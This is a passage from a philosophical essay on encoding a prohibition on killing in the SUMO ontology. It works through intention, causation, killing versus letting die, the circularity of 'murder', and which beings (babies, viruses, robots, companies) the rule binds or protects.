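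One response is to accept that Ann has broken the rule but hold that she should not be blamed for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and who will feel something about it that no spectator feels. The example supports the claim that the driver killed someone, but gives much less support to the claim that he did something forbidden. A rule that forbids killing even without fault is also hard to follow, since Ann could be sure of obeying it only by staying off the road.

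The other response is to add a condition about Ann's state of mind. Lawyers have several to offer. inariksit, in *Legal ontology*, quotes a proposal that any ontology for law should distinguish acting unintentionally, negligently, knowingly and intentionally. Each step up that scale removes some cases from the rule:

| What happens | Any killing | At least negligent | At least foreseen | Intended |
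|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's brakes fail without warning and she hits Bob | forbidden | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Ann has ignored a brake warning light for a month and hits Bob | forbidden | forbidden | not covered | not covered |
| Ann opens a sluice to save her crops, knowing that the water will drown Bob | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | not covered |
| Ann poisons Bob to inherit his house | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

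Negligence is awkward to define because it depends on another norm. Ann was negligent only if she ought to have had the brakes checked, so a rule against negligent killing needs a prior rule about how much care drivers owe to others. The definition of the act would then contain an obligation, but the ontology was supposed to describe the act without using norms.

For intention, it is tempting to require that the event belong to both `Killing` and `IntentionalProcess`. This excludes some cases correctly. An example rule that inariksit, in *SUMO*, quotes from a manual is that a sleeping person cannot perform an intentional action, so if Ann falls asleep at the wheel and hits Bob, she has not killed him intentionally. (She may have been negligent to drive when she was so tired.)

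But class membership is too crude to identify intentional killings. Suppose Ann shoots and kills Bob, thinking he is a deer. She fires intentionally, and on one common view of events, her firing the gun and her killing Bob are the same event. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. An event's class membership does not depend on how it is described, so if the shot is both an intentional process and a killing, the program will treat Ann as an intentional killer.

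A better condition is about what Ann wants to be true. SUMO has relations called `desires` and `believes` that link a person to a formula, and with them we could write:

```
(and
  (instance ?E Killing)
  (agent ?E ?X)
  (patient ?E ?Y)
  (holdsDuring (WhenFn ?E)
    (desires ?X (attribute ?Y Dead))))
```

The rule no longer covers the deer hunter, because she did not want Bob dead. It still covers someone who wants Bob dead and accidentally kills him when her brakes fail, because the formula requires only that the desire and the killing occur together. To exclude her, the rule would have to require that the desire be her reason for acting. SUMO's `hasPurpose`, which the current files use to give the purpose of tombs and death certificates, comes closer because it attaches the purpose to the thing itself. We would then require that the event have Bob's death as its purpose.

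If we replace `desires` with `believes`, so that Ann believes Bob will be dead afterwards, the rule also covers the sluice. The current files use this distinction in their axiom for suicide bombing, where the bomber believes he will die but need not desire it. The doctrine of double effect treats foreseen harm more leniently than intended harm, so it needs an ontology that distinguishes the two.

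Some killers neither want the death nor expect it. Studies de Jure's *9.3 murder* explains that legal malice also covers a defendant who is indifferent to whether the victim lives or dies. Indifference is hard to put into a knowledge base because a program with no record of Ann's wishes about Bob cannot infer that she has none. Someone would have to enter her indifference as a fact.

A moral rule can use different columns of the table for different cases, just as criminal codes have separate offences for different states of mind and punish them differently. But the English sentence has only one verb and one "may". I suspect most people who say it have deliberate killing in mind and would add at least the sluice case if asked.

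### What it takes to cause a death

Whatever Ann intends, she kills Bob only if she causes his death. Using the separate event of dying, we can try to supply the missing axiom:

```
(=>
  (and
    (agent ?E ?X)
    (causes ?E ?D)
    (instance ?D Death)
    (experiencer ?D ?Y))
  (and
    (instance ?E Killing)
    (patient ?E ?Y)))
```

If Ann's push causes Bob's death, the push is a killing and Bob is its patient. The program can now infer that an event is a killing. But the new axiom conflicts with the living-to-dead axiom when death takes time. Suppose Ann poisons Bob's tea on Monday and he dies on Friday. The poisoning caused his death, so it is a killing. The living-to-dead axiom then implies that Bob was dead just after the poisoning, which contradicts the program's record of him playing cards on Wednesday.

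One solution is to say that the killing lasts until Bob dies on Friday. *On Coreferring Text-extracted Event Descriptions with the aid of Ontological Reasoning* (Borgo, Bozzato and colleagues, 2016) treats a killing as an event that takes up an interval. The victim is alive before and throughout the interval and dead after it, and dying is a necessary part of the killing, not a later effect of it. This view also has an odd consequence, which Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed in *The Time of a Killing* (1971). If Ann dies in an accident on Wednesday, she is still killing Bob on Thursday.

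Donald Davidson argued instead that the killing is just the poisoning, though we can call it a killing only once Bob has died. Adopting this view in SUMO would require changing the old axiom so that the victim is dead at some later time, not immediately. This seems the better choice for a prohibition, because on Monday Ann did everything the rule is meant to prevent, leaving nothing for it to forbid on Thursday except failing to call a doctor.

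The word `causes` also needs a definition, and the obvious one is too broad. Under it, Ann's act caused Bob's death if he would not have died without it. According to one of Sigma KEE's axioms, everyone who is born dies. Bob would not have died if he had never been born, so his mother would have killed him by giving birth to him.

It also leaves out too much, since Bob was going to die anyway. This problem is most pressing when death is close. In *State v. Forrest* (1987), the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld the first-degree murder conviction of a man who shot his terminally ill father in a hospital bed. The father would soon have died of his illness, but nobody doubts that his son killed him. The living-to-dead axiom also counts this as a killing, because it has no condition about how long the victim had left.

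The definition should say that Ann causes Bob's death if her act makes him die earlier than he otherwise would have. If it counted any act that changed the time of his death, a doctor who gave him another month would count as causing his eventual death. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about a forest fire. Rain that delays the fire from May to June does not cause it, whereas something that brings a fire forward may well do so. Under this definition, Bob's mother does not cause his death either, because she did not shorten a life he would otherwise have had.

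The test also fails when two people cause a death together. Suppose Ann and a neighbour shoot Bob at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If either of them had not fired, Bob would still have died at the same time, so under the test neither of them killed him. The legal theorist Richard Wright developed a repair in the 1980s from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act is a cause if it is a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the result. Ann's shot and Bob's standing in its path are together sufficient for his death, but his standing there is not sufficient without her shot. Her shot is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the neighbour's.

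Under the rules of Borgo and colleagues, the program would record one killing rather than two, because they allow a killing to have several killers but rule out two killings of the same victim. They wanted software to recognize when different news stories describe the same event, and they worked with a collection of 482 news texts that mention 339 distinct events 1,744 times. Under their rules, two reports of killings with the same victim are certainly about one killing. The choice makes little difference to the prohibition, since one event with two agents breaks both Ann's ban and the neighbour's.

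The case where Ann acts through someone else matters much more. If she posts Bob a bomb and the postman unknowingly delivers it, most people would say that Ann killed Bob. If she pays the neighbour to shoot him, the neighbour is plainly the killer. Hart and Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free and deliberate act by another person usually breaks the chain of causes. On that view Ann has not killed Bob, and rule (5) permits her to hire an assassin. A dictator who had others do all his killing could also comply with the rule.

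An author can widen `causes` to include deaths that come about through other people's choices, but the rule may then count selling the gun as a killing. I think it is safer to leave the class of killings unchanged and add a separate prohibition on getting someone to kill. That prohibition can be written to apply only if Ann intends the killing, which the shopkeeper presumably does not.

### Killing and letting die

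Suppose Bob drowns while Ann, who could easily throw him a rope, watches from the pier. The linguist Cliff Goddard takes the main sense of the English verb "kill" to be doing something that causes a living thing not to be living any more. Ann did nothing, so she did not kill Bob in that sense. In SUMO, an agent is an active determinant of the event, so Ann does not seem to be one, and rule (5) does not cover her inaction.

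Philippa Foot defended the moral importance of this difference in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She distinguished a negative duty not to injure people from a positive duty to help them, and argued that the negative duty is usually stricter. Most of us let people in poor countries starve, which she thought was bad but not the same as sending them poisoned food. In a later paper she imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide. The driver may pass by one person who also needs help, but may not run over one person trapped on the road, even though one dies and five live in both cases.

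James Rachels replied to this way of thinking in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) with two cases that differ only in whether a man kills a child or lets him die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under, and watches him drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith. If so, the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself, and when killing seems worse it must be because of something else, such as the killer's motives.

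There are two good replies. First, Smith and Jones are equally wicked people, but this doesn't show that their acts are equally wrong, since we can already judge Jones's character from his readiness to kill. Second, Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it adds the same amount in every case. Shelly Kagan called this kind of argument the additive fallacy. Factors can interact, so a difference that doesn't matter in the bathroom might still be decisive on the road to the beach. Kagan was himself critical of Foot's distinction, which makes his objection more convincing. The objection answers Rachels's argument without showing that the distinction is right.

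A programmer can leave letting die out of `Killing` whichever side of this dispute they take. Rachels argued that what Jones did was as bad as killing the boy, not that it was a killing, so a programmer who agrees can write a separate, equally strict rule against letting die. One who sides with Foot can make that rule weaker.

Such a rule needs a way to represent an omission, and SUMO's events exist only if they occur, so there is no event of not throwing a rope. Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in *Norm and Action* (1963) that a person forbears from doing something if and only if he can do it and does not. With an invented class `Rescuing`, this becomes:

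```
(and
  (capability Rescuing agent ?X)
  (not
    (exists (?R)
      (and
        (instance ?R Rescuing)
        (agent ?R ?X)
        (patient ?R ?Y)))))
```

The SUMO relation `capability` means that ?X is able to fill a given role in a type of process. This condition is too general. If Ann is a strong swimmer, she is capable of rescuing Bob from drowning even when she is asleep in another country, so she would count as refraining from rescuing him and everyone else who drowns. The formula should also require that she can rescue Bob there and then, and that she knows he is in danger.

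Given those conditions, we can forbid the part that begins with `not`. Since Fφ is O¬φ, forbidding that there is no rescue makes a rescue obligatory. Unless she has already set a trap, Ann can obey every ban on killing at once by sitting still. But if Bob is drowning at one end of the beach and a stranger at the other, she cannot obey a duty to rescue each of them, and principle D does not allow both duties to hold. An author who, without saying so, defined `Killing` to include letting die would add duties to rescue, and the conflicts between them, to a rule that seems only to tell people what not to do.

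Some cases remain hard even when the classes are kept apart. If a father stops feeding his baby and the baby dies, most people would say that he killed it, but that a stranger who also failed to feed it did not. The difference is that the father had a duty to feed the baby. So a definition of killing that includes the father depends on a norm, just as negligence did.

Life support is difficult for another reason. Suppose Bob cannot breathe without a ventilator and Ann switches it off. Her action makes him die earlier, so by the causal axiom she has killed him. Yet if Ann is his doctor and Bob has asked her to stop, many people would say that she let him die of his illness. If she is an heir who has crept into the ward at night and switches it off with the same movement of her hand, they would say that she killed him.

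Foot noticed that "allowing" can mean removing an obstacle to a train of events, as well as failing to step in. Switching off a ventilator is allowing in the first sense. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), argued that it matters who was providing the aid. Roughly, someone who stops giving her own continuing help lets the person die, while someone who takes away another's help kills. This gives the right answer about the heir but is less clear about the doctor, since the hospital owns the ventilator and a nurse may have connected it.

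Neither idea is easy to find in SUMO. The current files have a medical rule that if a human does not breathe for more than five minutes, death is likely to follow. A program can use it to predict Bob's death after the ventilator stops, but the rule mentions no agent, so it does not help decide whether anyone killed him. In some cases, the definition of death can settle whether there was a killing. Sigma KEE links the English term "brain dead" to `Dead`. If Bob's brain has died and an author treats him as dead for that reason, he is not living just before the ventilator is switched off, so nobody can kill him. The list of linked terms alone is weak support for treating him as dead, because it also includes "asleep".

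### Why the rule should not say "murder"

Many people would rather write that no agent may murder another. "Murder" suggests a deliberate and unjustified act, so the word alone would seem to exclude both the driver and the self-defender.

In SUMO's current files, an instance of the class `Murder` has the attribute `Premeditated` if the murderer desired at some earlier time that the victim be dead. This axiom is in the file on law, while the living-to-dead axiom is in the main file. SUMO's *Manifest* lists both files as part of one installation, but a user who loads only the main file will not have the premeditation axiom.

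An earlier desire is a very low standard for premeditation. Suppose Ann wished Bob dead for a minute ten years ago, forgave him, and today kills him in a sudden rage. If this is murder, the axiom classifies it as premeditated. The axiom also leaves out planning, so a hired killer who prepares for months might not meet the condition if he cares only about the fee and not about whether the victim is dead.

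The law, too, has trouble separating premeditation from intention. Ferzan (2012), in *Plotting Premeditation's Demise*, points out that anyone who intends to kill already wants something, believes that killing will achieve it, and chooses to kill. Ferzan asks whether the deliberation in that choice is any different from premeditation. The answer can affect the sentence. In Rhode Island, by Ferzan's account, the sentence for first-degree murder was life, while for second-degree murder it could be as little as ten years. The prohibition doesn't need the distinction, because it also forbids Ann to kill Bob on impulse.

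The trouble with "murder" in the rule is more basic. Suppose it means wrongful killing:

```
Murder(e) ↔ Killing(e) ∧ Wrongful(e)
```

If murder means wrongful killing, "murder is forbidden" is true by definition. A pacifist can accept it, and so can someone who believes in duelling and the death penalty, because it doesn't settle which killings are wrongful. The rule therefore can't decide any case. If Bob attacks Ann and she kills him, the program must determine whether the killing was wrongful before it can apply the rule, but the rule was supposed to determine that.

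The legal definition of murder avoids the circle, at least partly. *§ 31.03 Murder* defines the common-law crime as intentionally killing another human being without justification (such as self-defence), excuse (such as insanity) or mitigating circumstance (such as sudden passion). If a lawyer can list these without using the word "wrongful", then the rule has content, but nearly all of it is in the list. An author might as well write "killing" and put the list in the rule as exception clauses, where readers can see it and disagree with it. Lawyers already have a neutral word, "homicide", which the legal encyclopedia entry *homicide* defines as the killing of one human being by another, including killings in self-defence and in war.

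SUMO's `perpetrator` role, which Ontology Portal lists as a special case of `agent`, poses a similar problem. If only wrongdoers are perpetrators, a rule that no perpetrator may kill leaves out the innocent driver but is as empty as the rule about murder.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) has an example in which Karli plans to kill a rival for a job, and writes the act as `murder(jan)`. A human reader will take the word "murder" to imply that the act is wrong before anything is proved, but a theorem prover uses only the axioms. If we replaced `murder` with `kill` throughout, every proof would still go through.

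The word "murder" is riskier when a rule is applied to data that other people have labelled. PropBank's *Rolesets*, a resource for language software, defines the verb "kill" as "cause to die, murder", as if the two were the same. *A Logical Approach to Criminal Case Investigation (2024)* has an ontology with nine categories of motive for murder, including defence or self-defence. This is harmless in a program that looks for suspects, but if someone combined its labels with a rule forbidding murder, the program would classify Ann as a murderer for defending herself against Bob, even though whoever wrote the rule chose the word "murder" to exempt her.

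## Who counts as an agent, and when two agents are distinct

Formula (5) uses the predicate `Agent` twice, in `Agent(x)` for those the rule binds and in `Agent(y)` for those it protects. If Ann smothers a newborn, almost everyone would want the rule to condemn her, so small children have to satisfy `Agent(y)`. But if a toddler kills the newborn by pulling a heavy lamp onto it, hardly anyone would want the rule to condemn the toddler, so small children should fail `Agent(x)`. The formula therefore needs two different predicates, one for those it binds and one for those it protects.

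The two positions correspond roughly to moral agents and moral patients. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), described moral agents as those who can apply moral principles to a decision and choose to act on them, which makes them accountable for what they do. Babies and wolves cannot do this, but Regan thought that we can still wrong them, and so classed them as moral patients. On this view Ann can wrong a wolf by killing it, whereas a wolf that kills a sheep does nothing wrong. (Regan reserved "moral patient" for those who are not also moral agents. In the wider and now more usual sense, Ann is both.)

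A rule that uses the same predicate for killer and victim presupposes that moral agents and moral patients are the same beings. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), called this the standard position. They contrasted it with the view that every moral agent is a moral patient but not every moral patient is a moral agent.

English law long ago set different requirements for the killer and the victim. William Blackstone's definition of murder, which EncycloSearch quotes, requires the killer to be "of sound memory and discretion" and the victim to be "any reasonable creature in being". Lawyers have traditionally taken "reasonable creature" to mean a human being, whether or not he or she can reason, so only the killer must be of sound mind.

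### The protected virus

According to Ontology Portal, the agent of a process in the current SUMO files may be "either animate or inanimate", so agents are not limited to beings that can have duties. The English verb *kill* can also take an inanimate subject, as in Merriam-Webster's example "frost killed the plants".

The agent role requires an `AutonomousAgent`, but that class is broad. According to Sigma KEE, `Group` is a subclass of `AutonomousAgent`, and the examples of groups are a flock of sheep, a herd of goats and the local Boy Scout troop. Organizations are also groups. Even the file system on Ann's laptop is an autonomous agent, because a line in the engineering file classifies file systems as groups.

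Viruses become agents by a different route. The current files have a relation called `invadingVirus`, which is a special case of `agent`. Suppose a virus, V, infects Bob, and someone enters the infection in the program:

```
(invadingVirus Infection1 V)     entered as data
(agent Infection1 V)             invadingVirus is a subrelation of agent
(instance V AutonomousAgent)     the agent role takes only autonomous agents
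```

V is an autonomous agent distinct from Ann, so the prohibition forbids her to kill V. If Ann is a doctor and gives Bob a drug that kills V, she has killed another agent. The prohibition also applies to V, which breaks it if Bob dies.

It is unclear whether a virus can be killed, because it may never have been alive. Sigma KEE's *Virus* describes it as an organism with some but not all of the usual characteristics of living things. Biologists' ontologies disagree about how to class viruses. Gene Ontology's *Virus terms (Completed 2012)* records that the group behind the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for describing what genes do, debated the question and agreed to class them as organisms. A listing at Ontobee puts them under "acellular structure" instead. If a programmer imports one of these ontologies to supply the biology, the choice could decide whether the rule forbids antiviral drugs,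 although the biologists were not thinking about ethics.

A 2001 glossary of SUMO defined the agent more narrowly, as whoever "voluntarily initiates" an action. That would exclude frost, viruses and the driver whose brakes fail. But the definition is only a comment, which a theorem prover ignores.

Under the formal axioms of 2001, the condition `Agent(y)` excludes nothing, because everything that Ann could kill is an agent. The living-to-dead axiom requires the victim of a killing to be alive just before it. SUMO's *Living comparison table* has an axiom that anything with a biological property, such as being alive, is an organism, and the hierarchy on SUMO's *Virus* puts `Organism` directly under `Agent`. This inference assumes that the axiom about biological properties also applies to properties that something has only for a time. The condition `Agent(x)` also excludes nothing, because only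 an agent can fill the agent role.

We could delete both conditions from (5) without changing what the rule forbids. It forbids anything from killing any other living thing, so Ann may not swat a mosquito or pull up a carrot, and a fox may not kill a hen.

SUMO's narrower class *CognitiveAgent* looks more suitable. It covers sentient agents that have responsibilities and can reason and plan, which is "essentially the legal/ethical notion of a person", according to its comment. Members can be nonhuman, such as chimpanzees, dolphins and extraterrestrials. But `Human` is a subclass, which implies that every newborn baby has responsibilities. SUMO's *CognitiveAgent comparison table* also includes organizations and their departments, with the Shell Corporation as an example. This implies that Shell is sentient, because cognitive agents are a kind of sentient agent.

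### Robots, companies and the organism axiom

The 2001 page for SUMO's class of killings has an axiom about both parties. In the notation of formula (5), it is:

```
∀e∀x∀y (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ patient(e,y) →
          Organism(x) ∧ Organism(y))
```

So killers and victims are always organisms. Suppose a warehouse robot runs over Bob and he dies. If someone enters this as a killing with the robot as its agent, the program infers that the robot is an organism. Under another SUMO axiom from 2001, an organism is alive whenever it acts, so the robot is alive too. If the program also has an axiom that no machine is an organism, it contains a contradiction. The causal axiom from the discussion of poisoning has the same effect even if nobody labels the event a killing, because it classifies any act by which an agent causes a death as a killing.

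If we remove the label and the causal axiom, the robot no longer counts as having killed anyone. Formula (5) still prohibits the robot from killing Bob, but the robot could not break that prohibition, even by running him over. If Ann sent the robot at Bob on purpose, the program can record her as the killer and the robot as her `instrument`, another of SUMO's case roles. If nobody sent it, Bob's death has no killer.

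The axiom gives a more sensible result for companies. Suppose Ann dissolves a bakery company that Bob founded. The company existed just before and doesn't exist just after, so this is a destruction in SUMO's sense, and its patient is an agent distinct from Ann. But a company is not an organism, so Ann has not killed it, and the rule does not prohibit what she did. An error arises only if software that processes newspaper text interprets "Ann killed the company" literally and infers that the company was once alive.

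The part of the axiom about victims adds little, because in the 2001 files anything alive is already an organism. The part about killers matters much more, because no other axiom on the page prevents a robot from being a killer.

It is harder to establish whether SUMO still has the organism axiom. The axiom does not appear in Sigma KEE's entries on being dead and on death, but those entries list only axioms that mention being dead or dying. The organism axiom mentions neither, so it would be absent from them even if SUMO still had it. Anyone who relies on the axiom should search the main file of their own installation. If the axiom is missing, a robot that counts as an autonomous agent can be a killer. A company probably still can't be a victim, because `Death` is a subclass of the processes that organisms undergo.

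The following table compares two ways of using a single predicate in both positions. "Bound" means under the prohibition.

| Being | "Agent" means moral agent | "Agent" means SUMO's 2001 class, with the organism axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | neither bound nor protected | bound and protected |
| Person in a permanent coma | neither bound nor protected | bound and protected |
| Dog | neither bound nor protected | bound and protected |
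| Embryo | neither bound nor protected | bound and protected, if it is an organism |
| Company | disputed | an agent, but can neither kill nor die |
| Robot | disputed | an agent, but can neither kill nor die |

A person in a coma counts as an agent in SUMO because of their past actions. In the 2001 snapshot of SUMO, something is an agent if and only if it is the agent of some process, and the process can happen at any time. If Bob bit an apple as a boy, he counts as an agent permanently, even in a coma. Whether an embryo counts is uncertain because the snapshot treats an embryonic structure as a developmental form of an organism or of a body part, which leaves open whether the embryo is already an organism.

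### Two predicates

The repair is to use different predicates in the two positions:

```
(6)  ∀x∀y (Bound(x) ∧ Protected(y) ∧ x ≠ y →
           Fₓ ∃e (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ patient(e,y)))
```

Suppose the world contains only Ann, Bob and a baby. All three are protected, but only the two adults are bound. Formula (6) then gives four prohibitions. Ann may not kill Bob or the baby, and Bob may not kill Ann or the baby. In general, if *b* beings are bound, *p* are protected and *k* are both, there are *bp* − *k* prohibitions, because the formula does not prohibit killing oneself.

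It's safer to let anything be the agent of a killing and restrict whom the rule binds than to build the restriction into the class of killings. Some SUMO classes do restrict their agents. In Sigma KEE, for example, the agent of an act of immigrating must be a human. But an axiom like this adds to the data instead of checking them, so if someone records that a goose immigrated to Canada, the program infers that the goose is human. In the same way, if only humans could kill, the program would infer that a wolf that killed Bob was human.

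Both predicates need definitions that don't assume the moral conclusion. If "protected" just means "wrong to kill", (6) is as uninformative as a rule against wrongful killing.

### Who is bound

The rule could bind everything that can act. Nobody would then need to examine a killer's mind to find out whether the rule applied. But the program would report a violation whenever a toddler or a dog caused someone's death, and it is odd to put a dog under a duty that it cannot understand.

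Limiting `Bound` to moral agents excludes the dog, but we then need to add a time. Bob may be a moral agent on Monday but not on Friday, after a psychotic breakdown. If the rule doesn't apply to him on Friday and he kills someone, he has not violated it, and there is nothing to excuse. Many people would rather say that the killing was forbidden but Bob is not to blame. Blackstone's definition of murder requires the killer to be of sound mind, so it excludes Bob from the start, whereas modern criminal law usually treats insanity as a defence. If a program has to detect the killing and also decide what to do about Bob, it is better to keep him under the rule and record the excuse separately.

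Companies are a more contested case. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organized group can form judgements that do not simply copy its members' views, and that we can hold such a group responsible. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict a company of manslaughter when a gross failure in how senior management ran it causes a death. The main argument against binding companies is that they act only through people, who are already under the prohibition. But binding the company as well does not release anyone, because (6) gives each bound being its own prohibition. It can also help when a death results from many small failures and no single employee did enough to count as the killer. SUMO's `Group` is too broad for this purpose because it includes flocks of sheep, which make no decisions as a flock, so `Organization` is closer.

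Whether the prohibition should bind artificial systems depends partly on what being bound involves. Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. Neither definition requires a mind. In their terms, such a system can be accountable, meaning that it is the source of a harm and people should correct it or switch it off, without being responsible in the sense that makes blame appropriate.

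The engineering standard IEEE 7007-2021, a set of linked ontologies for describing ethical behaviour in robots, separates the questions in a similar way. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) explains that norms can restrict what a robot does. In one of its examples, a robot advises rescue teams during a flood under the prohibition "It is forbidden to evacuate people into an unsafe area". When an area is unsafe, a rule disables the robot's option of sending people there, so the norm binds the robot by limiting its choices.

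The standard's axioms nevertheless prevent anyone from assigning responsibility for a violation to an autonomous system that acts alone. Houghtaling and colleagues argue that such a system has no legal personality, cannot tell right from wrong, and would not be affected by any sanction. If a care robot fails to give a patient medicine on time, a human operator might trace the violation to a badly assembled part, and responsibility would then fall on the company that designed the robot. A robot can share responsibility for certain violations only if humans are also involved.

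Floridi and Sanders use the term "moral agent" for systems that the standard would exclude, but they agree with the standard that blame belongs to people. This suggests that formula (6) should bind the robot and that a separate rule should specify who answers for it. The warehouse robot's designers can then build the prohibition into it, and Bob's death counts as a violation that someone has to explain. The danger is that a company will blame only the robot. Without the separate rule, a program could report that the robot had broken its prohibition without reporting who else was responsible.

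### Who is protected

The narrowest reading of `Protected` includes only moral agents. It fits the view that morality is a bargain, in which Ann agrees not to kill Bob if he agrees not to kill her. A baby has nothing to offer in return. Defenders can reply that parents would insist on protecting their children, but that would not guarantee protection for an orphan whom nobody wants.

Another option is to protect all humans. This criterion is easy for a program to check and covers babies and people in comas. Peter Singer objected in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that species is no better than race as a basis for moral standing, and that some animals have at least as much awareness as a newborn baby. One reply is that a baby is the kind of being that normally grows up to reason, even if a particular baby never will. Singer's supporters doubt that facts about other members of a kind can affect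 how we should treat an individual.

Regan would protect every "subject of a life", meaning a being with beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of its own future and a welfare that matters to it. He was confident that this covers normal mammals over a year old, and proposed giving babies the benefit of the doubt. It doesn't cover Bob in a permanent coma, but Regan presented the criterion as sufficient but not necessary for moral standing.

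Embryos are hard to classify on any view. Don Marquis argued in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989) that killing is wrong because it takes away a valuable future. A fetus normally has such a future, and so does Bob unless his coma is permanent. But an embryo in its first two weeks can still split into twins, so it isn't clear whose future it has. According to EncycloSearch, some countries treat a fetus as a legal person and count killing a pregnant woman as a double homicide.

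We could protect everything alive, but Ann has to kill some living things to eat. A strict prohibition with a very wide `Protected` would soon be violated so often that everyone would ignore the violations. An author who cares about animals would do better to write several rules, with a strict one for humans and, for other animals, weaker ones that can be overridden when enough is at stake.

Adding robots or programs to `Protected` has no effect on its own, since only living things can be killed. Houghtaling and colleagues hold that nobody can wrong or harm an autonomous system. Someone who disagrees would need to prohibit a different class of acts, such as deleting a system or permanently shutting it down.

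*A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (DeBellis, 2018) defines a moral agent very differently, as an agent that places value on events and states. In the ontology, agents cause events and events cause states. DeBellis encoded over 40 moral choices from philosophy, psychology and biology, including trolley cases, to model an innate human capacity for moral judgement. A dog that enjoys its walks and dreads the vet would seem to qualify as a moral agent, although it has no duties. The definition is therefore too wide for `Bound`, but it is quite a good start for `Protected`, where it resembles Regan's.

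The two ontologies also assign duties differently. In the IEEE standard, an agent is a physical object, and its rights and obligations come with a role, such as caregiver, that it can take up and leave. DeBellis links moral agents to a moral system that justifies their choices, but being a moral agent in that ontology doesn't guarantee protection. Under the utilitarian system, the program picks the option with the highest mean well-being. If the program leaves the dead out of the calculation, it would favour killing anyone whose well-being is below average, as long as this didn't upset the others.

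### Suicide and consent

The condition x ≠ y excludes suicide from the rule. SUMO classifies suicide as a killing, so without the condition, (6) would forbid it to everyone whom the rule both binds and protects. An author who wants to forbid suicide, which Kant and many religious traditions have held to be wrong, can delete the condition without changing the class of killings.

Biologists have instead built the condition x ≠ y into a class of events. ZFIN's *killing of cells of another organism* gives the Gene Ontology's definition of a process in which one organism kills the cells of another. The definition excludes cells that die from causes of their own. If SUMO's `Killing` were defined this way, the rule wouldn't need that condition, but forbidding suicide would require a new class.

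A suicide bombing has several patients. SUMO's current axioms imply that the bomber is dead afterwards, and if Bob dies too, the bomber has also killed someone else. The rule therefore forbids the event because of Bob's death, whatever it implies about the bomber's own death.

In assisted suicide, whether (6) forbids the act depends on who performs the final step. Suppose Bob is dying and asks Ann for help. If she brings him a lethal drug and he takes it, Bob is both agent and patient, and (6) forbids nothing. If she administers the drug, she has killed him, and the rule forbids it even though he asked. Swiss law draws the line in much the same place. It allows people to help with a suicide unless their motives are selfish, but it punishes killing at the victim's request.

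Critics find this line arbitrary. If a machine gives the drug when someone presses a key, it is hard to see why it should matter so much whether Bob presses it himself or nods to Ann to press it. The best defence is that someone who has to perform the last act himself can change his mind until the end, and nobody else can misread his wishes. This is a good reason for a cautious law, but a weaker objection to Ann's act if Bob is fully conscious, has asked for months and can no longer move his hands.

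Rule (6) requires x and y to be distinct but doesn't mention consent. An author who thinks that Ann may kill Bob at his request has to add a condition that the victim has not consented. The consent must apply to a description of what Ann would do, because the killing hasn't happened yet and may never happen. The condition must also specify a time, since Bob can withdraw his consent. Even then the rule would permit duels, in which both people agree to the risk of being shot. Most people who accept killing on request also want the victim to be seriously ill and free from pressure, and each of these requirements would need its own predicate.

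### What identity decides

In logic, identity (=) has two basic principles. Everything is identical to itself, and if a is b, then whatever is true of a is true of b. So if something is true of Ann but not of Bob, they are different people.

SUMO treats being dead and being alive as opposites, so if Ann kills Bob and survives, a program can prove that they are distinct because one is dead and the other is alive. But a prohibition has to apply before the killing, when the program may have no fact that separates them. Without an axiom that Ann is not Bob, the program cannot derive that she is forbidden to kill him, and it won't report an error.

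A group is never identical to one of its members, even if it has only one. Suppose Ann runs a company alone and kills herself at work. If a program attributes everything she does there to the company, the killing has two agents. The condition x ≠ y exempts Ann because she is also the victim, but the company is distinct from her, so her suicide counts as a prohibited killing by the company. The 2001 files avoid this result because, although they require the agent of an organizational process to be an organization or a member of one, they don't imply that an organization does whatever its members do.

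Treating groups as agents can also distort the number of victims. If someone kills all five members of a club, there are five victims. If the formal rule also allows groups to die, the club itself counts as a victim, which makes six.

Conjoined twins show that the answer can depend on what we are counting. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate twins known as Jodie and Mary. Mary lived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood for both. The operation would kill Mary, but without it both would probably die within months. The judges treated Mary as a person in her own right, and one asked whether she was a "reasonable creature", the phrase in Blackstone's definition. Under (6) the surgeons may not perform the operation, since Mary is protected and none of them is Mary. If the twins had counted as one person, the operation would have been more like an amputation.

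In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argued that twins who have two heads but share most of one body are two people but only one organism. If a program's individuals are organisms, it would count these twins as one individual, and if one killed the other, the program would record a suicide. Biologists' ways of grouping living things don't help much here, because they serve other purposes. LIMSWiki, for instance, lists a pair of permanently attached anglerfish alongside multicellular organisms such as mushrooms. The variables in (6) should therefore range over people or other subjects, even if SUMO's axioms for killing are about organisms.

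Copies of a program raise the same question about counting. Suppose the same software runs on two computers, and the copy on one deletes the copy on the other. The copies are in different places, so they are distinct individuals. But if the rule's variables range over pieces of software, there is only one individual, and it has deleted part of itself. Both descriptions are equally consistent with the principles of identity, so the rule's author has to choose between them according to what the rule is meant to protect. If it protects the software and its stored memories, the deletion destroys nothing that matters as long as another copy has them all, but if each running copy has experiences of its own, the deletion has ended one of them.

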